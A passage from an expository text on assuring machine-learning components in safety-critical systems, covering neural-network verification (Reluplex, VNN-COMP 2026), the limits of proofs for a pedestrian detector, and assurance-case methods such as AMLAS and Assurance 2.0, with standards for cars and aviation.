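One requirement was that the score for "clear of conflict" (the advisory that no turn is needed) should stay on the favourable side of a fixed threshold if the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks, in about 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. It also proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead.

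Another requirement was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advisory when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so they may continue to advise a turn after the danger has passed. The error was in the requirement, and a proof can show only that a network meets the requirement as written.

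### Bound propagation with two neurons

Bound propagation is usually faster than an exact search. It starts with the range of each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each unit's output. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU units, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose that y must never exceed 1.5.

1. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1.
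2. The sum y therefore lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the requirement.
3. Split on the first unit. If it is active, x is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0, and y is between 0 and 1.
4. If the first unit is inactive, x is between −1 and 0 and the first unit outputs 0. The second unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, and so y is again between 0 and 1.

The requirement holds in both cases, so it holds for every x in the range. The range in step 2 was too wide because the calculation ignored that the two units cannot both output a positive number.

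A better method, linear bound propagation, bounds each unit's output with a straight line instead of a constant. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. These two bounds add to 1, so y cannot exceed 1, and no split is needed. In larger networks the bounds are rarely this exact, so the tools combine them with splits.

### What verification tools can do in 2026

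Researchers compare such tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 per cent), proving the requirement in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The tool uses linear bound propagation with splits and runs on graphics processors.

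| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Convolutional networks for small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

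Tools now check collision-avoidance requirements much faster than they did in 2017. The 186 problems come from the ten requirements that Katz and colleagues checked that year, when some runs took days or never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

For images, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a verification problem is. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 and transformer problems and had removed the easiest ones, while some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change. Transformers are also harder to bound than ReLU networks because they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation.

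Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. Any false proofs among them would probably go unnoticed, because the α,β-CROWN team had also filtered out transformer problems with easily found counterexamples. ACT had ten incorrect results on other problems. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems without a penalty, although its developers had an AI coding tool write it in two months.

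Rounding is another source of error, because most proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, while the computer that runs the network rounds every number. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex could not fully guarantee its own results because of rounding. An assurance case that uses a proof therefore also needs evidence about the tool that produced it. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

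### Why the pedestrian detector has no such proof

The collision-avoidance requirements are easy to write down because they can be stated in terms of the network's inputs. "Another aircraft directly ahead" is a range of distances and angles. The pedestrian detector's inputs are pixel values, and no known formula picks out the images that show a pedestrian. If engineers had such a formula, they could use it as the detector instead of training a network.

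For image networks, researchers therefore usually instead try to prove that the network's answer on a labelled test image stays the same when any or all of the pixels change by a small amount. Like a Lipschitz certificate, such a proof shows that the answer is stable in a small region. It also shows that the answer is correct throughout that region, assuming such small changes never alter the correct label.

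That assumption is safe only because the regions are tiny. In the competition's transformer problems, each colour value may change by one level out of 255. Suppose the detector has a proof of this kind for one video image of a person crossing the road. A tenth of a second later the person has moved, and pixels at the edge of the figure have changed from the colour of a coat to the colour of the road, often by dozens of levels, so the proof does not cover the new image. Proofs for a million test images would leave nearly all the images between them uncovered, and the detector's answers on those images would still depend on its inductive bias.

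Larger regions are difficult for both the tools and the networks. In one set of 45 competition problems, on networks that recognise traffic signs, the winner found counterexamples for 36 and proved none. Another set allows for camera movement, which is closer to what happens on a road, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

A more promising approach replaces the missing formula with a second network that generates images. In one set of competition problems, the generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a view of a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the picture. Together, the two networks have only five inputs, one of which is the correct distance. A tool can therefore check the estimate for every picture the generator could draw within the given input ranges. The winner proved eight of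 these 21 problems, found counterexamples for 12 and left one unsettled.

Engineers could do the same for pedestrians, but the proof would cover only the generator's pictures. The generator is itself a learned component, and its inductive bias and training data determine which scenes it can draw. If it never draws a person with an umbrella at dusk, a proof that the detector finds everyone in the generated pictures does not cover that person. The generator may also draw a scene wrongly, for example by placing a vehicle at 25 m when the input was 20 m, and the proof would then use the wrong distance as the correct answer. An engineer who relies on such a proof must therefore show, with evidence from real images, that the generator's pictures are accurate and cover the operational design domain.

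## Writing the assurance argument

Each kind of evidence described so far supports a different claim about the pedestrian detector. An assurance argument combines this evidence into a case for putting the detector in a car. For that case to be honest, the assumptions about untested inputs must be explicit at each step.

### The parts of an argument

A claim is a statement about a system that is either true or false, such as "the detector misses at most one demand in 10,000". Evidence, such as a signed test report, establishes facts a reviewer can trust. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as a bridging rule between what engineers know or assume and the claim they want to establish.

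An assumption is a claim that the argument uses without supporting it. A defeater is a specific reason a claim might be false, such as that the people who labelled the test recordings overlooked some pedestrians. Engineers can answer a defeater with more evidence, weaken the claim until the defeater no longer applies, or record the defeater as a remaining doubt.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes the claim that a safety engineer would ideally like to make as a contract:

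for every input i, A(i) implies G(i, M(i)).

Here A(i) means that the input meets the stated assumptions about the road and the car, M(i) is the component's output, and G is what the output must guarantee. Burton concludes that nobody can prove that the contract holds for all inputs of a realistic system, so engineers must infer this from evidence about the design and its performance. In practice they replace this claim with the weaker one that the contract fails rarely enough on average. Learned models fail on particular kinds of input, so a measured failure rate is a less reliable estimate than it would be if every input were equally likely to cause a failure.

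### AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building a safety case for a learned component while developing the component itself. Borg and colleagues used it for SMIRK. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method's six stages with a network that detects stop signs. The last column of the table adds an inductive assumption behind each stage of that example.

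| Stage | Stop-sign example | What the example assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scope | Detect a stop sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres | Missed frames are spread out enough for the car to stop in time |
| 2. Requirements for the model | A mean average precision of at least 0.90 in all listed conditions | The list includes every condition that causes many errors |
| 3. Data | Images of every viable combination of those conditions | Images taken in Germany are a good guide to British roads |
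| 4. Model learning | Start from a network trained for a self-driving truck | What the network learned for the truck suits the car |
| 5. Verification | Measure how much simulated fog the network tolerates | Real fog affects the network as simulated fog does |
| 6. Deployment | Compress the network for the car's computer and repeat the tests | Future roads resemble the ones in the test images |

AMLAS provides an argument pattern for each stage. The pattern is a diagram of claims with blanks for project details. Each claim branches into narrower claims until every branch ends in evidence or an assumption.

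The data stage requires many images even in this small example. Paterson and colleagues list four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes up to 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the detection rate within one combination is at least 95 per cent takes 59 independent images without a miss. All the combinations together would need about 102,000 images, which would still cover only the listed conditions.

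Inductive bias belongs mainly in the fourth stage. The pattern for that stage includes a claim that the type of model is appropriate for meeting the safety requirements, supported by a log of the developers' decisions. In the example, the log records that the developers chose YOLO, a widely used object detector, because it had worked in other driving projects. They then trained many candidates, found several that met the requirements, and picked one with a good balance between missed signs and false detections.

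These are sensible reasons, but they concern average performance. They don't tell a reviewer how the chosen network is likely to treat an untested image, or how it differs there from the candidates that the developers rejected. A log that stated the inductive bias would also record:

- any rule that the architecture enforces for every input, with the proof and a check on the finished network;
- preferences that the developers measured on their own images, such as how much accuracy the network loses when a tester disrupts local shapes;
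- the data used for pretraining, and the assumption behind each kind of augmentation;
- how often networks trained with other random seeds disagree with the chosen one, and on which kinds of image.

Such a log would still be incomplete, but it would give a reviewer something specific to challenge, which "YOLO has worked before" does not.

Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that AMLAS covers only the learned component and recommend combining it with guidance for the whole system. They also list open questions, including how to define precise safety metrics for a learned model and how to justify the requirements for its data.

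### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, which applies a stricter test to each step of an argument. A step is deductive if the truth of its subclaims guarantees the claim above them, and inductive if it only makes that claim likely. In a set of slides, Rushby (2017) described assurance arguments as inductive overall, because knowledge of the world and of the system is always incomplete, and regretted that "inductive" has so many other meanings.

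Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, now ask for deductive steps. If the subclaims merely suggest the claim, they argue, then either the step is fallacious or a subclaim is missing. Engineers should find the missing part and write it down as a side-claim, so that

(side-claim and subclaims) imply the claim.

For example, an engineer may argue that a system is safe because it handles each hazard on a list. The side-claim is that the list is complete and that the engineer has considered combinations of hazards.

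Mitchell's definition of inductive bias has the same form, with the bias B in place of the side-claim. So if an engineer argues that a network is right about an untested image because it fits its training data, the missing side-claim is that B is true. Making the step deductive turns the bias into a premise that a reviewer can question, though the argument still depends on it. For a deep network, it also makes clear that nobody can write the premise out in full.

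The premises of a deductive argument can still be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want confidence in them to be "indefeasible", meaning that reviewers have examined the doubts so thoroughly that no remaining doubt would change the decision.

Assurance 2.0 allows only five kinds of step. Three of them are enough to turn a held-out test into a claim about the detector:

1. Concretion makes a vague claim precise. "The detector is reliable enough" becomes "its pfd is at most 0.0001 under this operational profile".
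2. Evidence incorporation connects a report to a claim about what somebody measured: "this network missed none of 29,956 test demands".
3. Substitution replaces the measured claim with a useful one by applying a theory, in this case the formula for a failure-free test. The side-claim is that the demands were independent draws from the profile and had the right labels.

The other two kinds are decomposition, which divides a claim into parts such as separate hazards, and calculation, which works out one quantity from others. Even with its side-claim, the substitution in step 3 is not quite deductive, because a detector worse than the limit could still have passed the test, with a probability below 5 per cent. The engineer has to state the corresponding 95 per cent confidence level as part of the claim.

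Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the gap between measured and useful claims with American bombers in the Second World War. Returning aircraft had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald concluded that the engines needed the armour, despite having fewer holes, because the count covered only aircraft that had survived. A test set built from recordings in which the current detector had reported a pedestrian would have the same flaw, since it would leave out the people the detector missed.

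They also recommend asking how well a piece of evidence E separates a claim C from its opposite. One measure, which they credit to Good and Turing, is

log [P(E if C is true) / P(E if C is false)].

Suppose the claim is that the detector recognises people by their figures and not by the reflective vests that every volunteer wore. A perfect score on more images of volunteers in vests is equally likely whichever cue the detector uses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the weight of evidence is zero, however many images there are. Now suppose a tester digitally removes the vests and the detector still finds the people. If the probability of that result is 0.9 for a detector that relies on figures and 0.01 for one that relies on vests, the weight of evidence is log₁₀ 90, or about 1.95.

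Measures like this help engineers choose evidence, but a single confidence score for a whole argument is less trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study in which Graydon and Holloway found that all 12 methods they examined for calculating such scores could produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect this is because the methods were meant to measure confidence and check the logic at once, so Assurance 2.0 checks the logic first.

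Their paper mainly concerns conventional systems, and they discuss machine learning elsewhere. The difference matters because they think confidence in a system is justified only if engineers understand almost completely how it works. Engineers understand the hand-written brake program that well, but not the network.

### A worked argument for the pedestrian detector

The table lists four claims about the detector. The ten groups in the second claim could include wheelchair users, people pushing bicycles after dark and people with umbrellas at dusk.

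| Claim | Evidence | Inductive assumption | A defeater | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On average, it misses at most one demand in 10,000 | 29,956 demands from the operational profile without a miss | Future demands follow the same profile | The recording cars rarely drove on wet winter evenings | Supported at 95% confidence |
| In each of ten named groups, it misses at most one demand in 1,000 | 5,296 staged demands per group without a miss | Staged encounters resemble real ones in that group | All the volunteers in wheelchairs were adults | Supported for these groups only |
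| It always gives a scene and its mirror image the same answer | A proof from the design and a check of the finished software | None | An update crops one side of the image first | Supported for every input |
| It is right about every image in the ODD | All of the above | The network generalises correctly to every untested image | A second network passed the same tests but answers differently | Not supported |

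The average claim does not depend on the network's inductive bias. Its assumption is about the roads and the sampling, so an engineer can investigate the defeater by comparing the recording dates with traffic and weather statistics. If wet evenings are too rare in the test set, the engineer can record more of them or restrict the claim to the conditions that the cars covered.

The claim about named groups rules out a detector that meets the average limit but often misses people in a rare group. If people pushing bicycles after dark make up one demand in 5,000, a detector could miss half of them and still meet the average limit. Under the group claim it may miss only one in 1,000 of them. Because there are ten groups, the test for each allows only a 0.5 per cent chance of passing wrongly, which keeps the total chance of a wrong pass to at most 5 per cent. This makes each group's test longer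 than usual, and the whole test needs 52,960 staged demands. Applying the stricter limit of one in 10,000 to each group would take about 530,000.

An engineer might want to extend this claim from ten groups to all pedestrians. Assurance 2.0 requires this step to have a side-claim that the ten groups include every pedestrian. That side-claim is false, and a longer list would not obviously make it true, because nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian is.

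For the claim about mirror images, the developers build in the symmetry by averaging the network's scores for each scene and its reflection. The average is exactly the same whichever score comes first, provided the computer runs the network the same way each time. If developers compress the network for the car's computer, as in the AMLAS example, they have to repeat the tests for the average and the groups, but the symmetry still holds as long as they keep the averaging step. The claim is useful but narrow, because a detector that misses a person with an umbrella at the left kerb will also miss that person's mirror image at the right kerb.

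The last claim applies Burton's contract to single images. The tests in the table cannot establish it, because two networks could pass them all and still disagree about whether an untested image shows a pedestrian. One network would then be wrong, although the evidence for both is the same. Only a premise about how the networks generalise could distinguish them, and none of the tests supplies one.

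An assurance case should therefore leave this claim out, and its top claim about the car must not depend on it. The case should state the omission so the designers of the rest of the system know what they have to handle.

### How the rest of the system can help

The remaining risk is that the detector will miss someone whom no test represented. Designers can add a second channel, make the car more cautious, or narrow the conditions in which the system operates. Each measure needs its own claim and assumption.

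Suppose the whole system may fail to brake on at most one demand in a million, and a radar serves as a second channel that can trigger the brakes alone. Since the camera component may miss one demand in 10,000, the radar must catch at least 99 per cent of the people the camera misses. To show this at 95 per cent confidence, engineers need 299 camera misses, all of which the radar caught. At the camera's permitted miss rate, collecting them would take about three million demands, roughly as many as testing the whole system directly.

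Redundancy can therefore make the car safer without reducing the testing needed to show that it is safe. To test less, an engineer needs some other reason to believe that the radar detects what the camera misses. The physics of the two sensors provides part of that reason, but not for people hidden from both.

A cautious fallback changes what the car does when perception may be poor. The National Academies committee gives the example of a vision system that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, which may let the system recognise the object, and at night it could brighten its headlights. The fallback works only if the network's output indicates uncertainty, so a confident error would not trigger it.

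The designers can avoid that weakness by basing the fallback on driving conditions instead of the network's output. Suppose that, on wet evenings, the tests support the detector's limit only for people within 20 metres. Ignoring reaction time, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² on a wet road can stop within 20 metres from √(2 × 5 × 20), or about 14 m/s (51 km/h). The car could use a rain sensor and a light sensor to enforce this speed limit regardless of the network's output. The argument then relies on two simple sensors and an assumption about the road's grip, and engineers know how to check both.

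Narrowing the ODD removes difficult inputs from the claim. If the system switches off in rain after sunset, the assurance case no longer has to cover the person with the umbrella at night, but that person is still on the road and now depends entirely on the driver. Regulation also limits how far a manufacturer can narrow the ODD, since the US standard for automatic emergency braking will require systems to detect pedestrians in darkness. The car must also recognise when it has left its ODD. The committee warns that if a learned component makes that judgement, its errors also threaten safety.

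### Disagreement over the remaining uncertainty

Researchers broadly agree that such doubts exist but differ on how to handle them. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) defines assurance uncertainty as a lack of confidence that an argument is complete and valid. Burton and Herd argue that engineers must acknowledge this uncertainty explicitly and offset the risk by limiting the complexity of the conditions in which the system operates.

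They grade uncertainty on four levels, adapted from work by the economist Sheila Dow. Applied to the detector's failure-free test, the levels separate doubts that are easy to confuse:

| Level | Kind of uncertainty | In the detector's test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Randomness in the world itself | Which pedestrians happen to cross |
| 2 | Statistical confidence in a measurement | The 5% chance of passing a detector at the limit |
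| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | Whether the test demands match the operational profile |
| 4 | Whether engineers understand the structure of the problem | Whether they know what kinds of pedestrian exist |

Testing with more demands of the same kind reduces only the uncertainty at level 2. A report that gives only a confidence level therefore omits the uncertainties that matter most when the component encounters an unfamiliar pedestrian.

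Burton and Herd examine their own pedestrian detector and rate the uncertainty about what constitutes a pedestrian as severe, possibly amounting to complete ignorance. One of their remedies is to require the system to detect every obstacle, human or not. The specification then no longer has to define a pedestrian, but the car may also brake for harmless objects such as a drifting plastic bag. Their argument structure includes the claim that the chosen machine-learning technology is sufficient for the safety requirements. They suggest supporting this claim by matching the complexity of the model to that of the task, but the success of very large networks makes that criterion doubtful.

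The National Academies committee finds that the validity of learned components depends on assumptions that developers cannot check before deployment, especially when the components must detect unfamiliar objects or recognise that they have left their operational domain. For example, developers can test a novelty detector only on novelties already collected, and must assume that future ones will resemble them. The committee also finds that developers must redesign learned components to maintain verified accuracy throughout their operational domain.

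These two findings are hard to satisfy together. The committee proposes dividing the domain into an exhaustive catalogue of scenarios, setting a required accuracy for each, and collecting enough data to meet it. For the detector, this would extend the claim about ten groups to a much longer list. It would protect rare scenarios that an overall average neglects, but developers would still have to assume that the list is complete, since nobody can test this in advance. The committee suggests that several teams write their requirements independently and compare them. Agreement would be encouraging, though teams with similar experience could overlook the same people.

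Bloomfield and Rushby rely more on evidence from use, and describe how confidence in an aircraft can grow in stages. If engineers are 95 per cent confident that a system has no critical faults, a period without failures makes it likely that a period ten times as long will also be free of critical failures. Regulators initially need confidence only in the first few aircraft for the first few months, and can extend it as flying hours accumulate. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest that 10,000 hours of testing might be adequate at the start. This reasoning depends on a credible belief that the system has no critical faults. Engineers cannot hold that belief about a pedestrian detector with a permitted miss rate, so field evidence would build confidence in it more slowly.

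Using a system can also reveal hazards that nobody anticipated. Paterson and colleagues report that a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, developed with AMLAS, sometimes classified a case correctly but marked too little of the affected tissue. Its developers had not identified this hazard during design, so they reopened the hazard analysis. When an emergency brake's detector misses a pedestrian, there is no detection to record, but developers could search for occasions when the driver braked hard and the detector detected nothing.

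*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes estimating how well an automated parking system's object detector is likely to perform while the car is driving. A probabilistic model makes this estimate from the current rain, fog, lighting and other conditions. The estimate could show that a foggy evening is riskier than a clear one, but on a given evening it would be the same for a person with an umbrella as for anyone else.

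The monitor also has an inductive bias. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine the limits of the ODD by fitting decision trees to simulated drives. Two of the learned rules apply in heavy rain at more than 57 km/h. With other conditions equal, they place the car inside its ODD if visibility is below about 2.6 km and outside it if visibility is better. That looks backwards, at least if the rules, like the paper's list of conditions, express fog as visibility in metres. An engineer would have to check every learned boundary before relying on it in an assurance case.

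The most cautious approach is to keep learned components off the safety-critical path. For example, a network could plan a smooth route while a simple, hand-written subsystem could override it and stop the car. This is the strongest option when conventional sensors can measure everything the subsystem needs. It is less suitable for an emergency brake that must distinguish people from harmless objects, because no one has written a conventional program that recognises pedestrians reliably.

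For the detector in this example, Burton and Herd's approach fits the available evidence best. Engineers can support claims about the average and about each named group, and list the doubts that remain. Current evidence about a camera network does not verify its accuracy across the whole domain, though doing so is a reasonable goal for research. Field monitoring helps with the doubts at levels 3 and 4, provided the design already limits the harm while the evidence accumulates.

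### What the rules ask for in late 2026

The main documents for cars are voluntary. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on road vehicles and artificial intelligence, as a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full ISO standard. Burton and Herd, writing while it was in development, describe it as building on ISO 21448, the standard for hazards caused by a function's limitations rather than by a fault. ISO/PAS 8800 has separate clauses on assurance arguments and on selecting AI technologies, so a developer who follows it has a natural place to justify the choice of model.

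UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case. According to the National Academies committee, developers must support each safety claim with evidence and logical reasoning, and must cover design decisions as well as tests. The standard's third edition, from 2023, added autonomous trucks.

In aviation, EASA has proposed rules on trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice is a consultation draft and doesn't bind applicants. Its comment period closed in March 2026. The joint standard ED-324/ARP6983, from the European body EUROCAE and the US-based SAE International, describes a process for developing learned components used in aircraft and on the ground. It is meant to give developers and regulators a common way to show that a component meets such rules.

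EASA's Concept Paper already covers the choice of model, but the bias it addresses is statistical. The argument patterns in AMLAS and in Burton and Herd's paper include a justification for the type of model, but neither has a separate claim about inductive bias. An applicant can still state the inductive bias in that justification, with the measurements and known gaps, so that the reviewer can look for defeaters.
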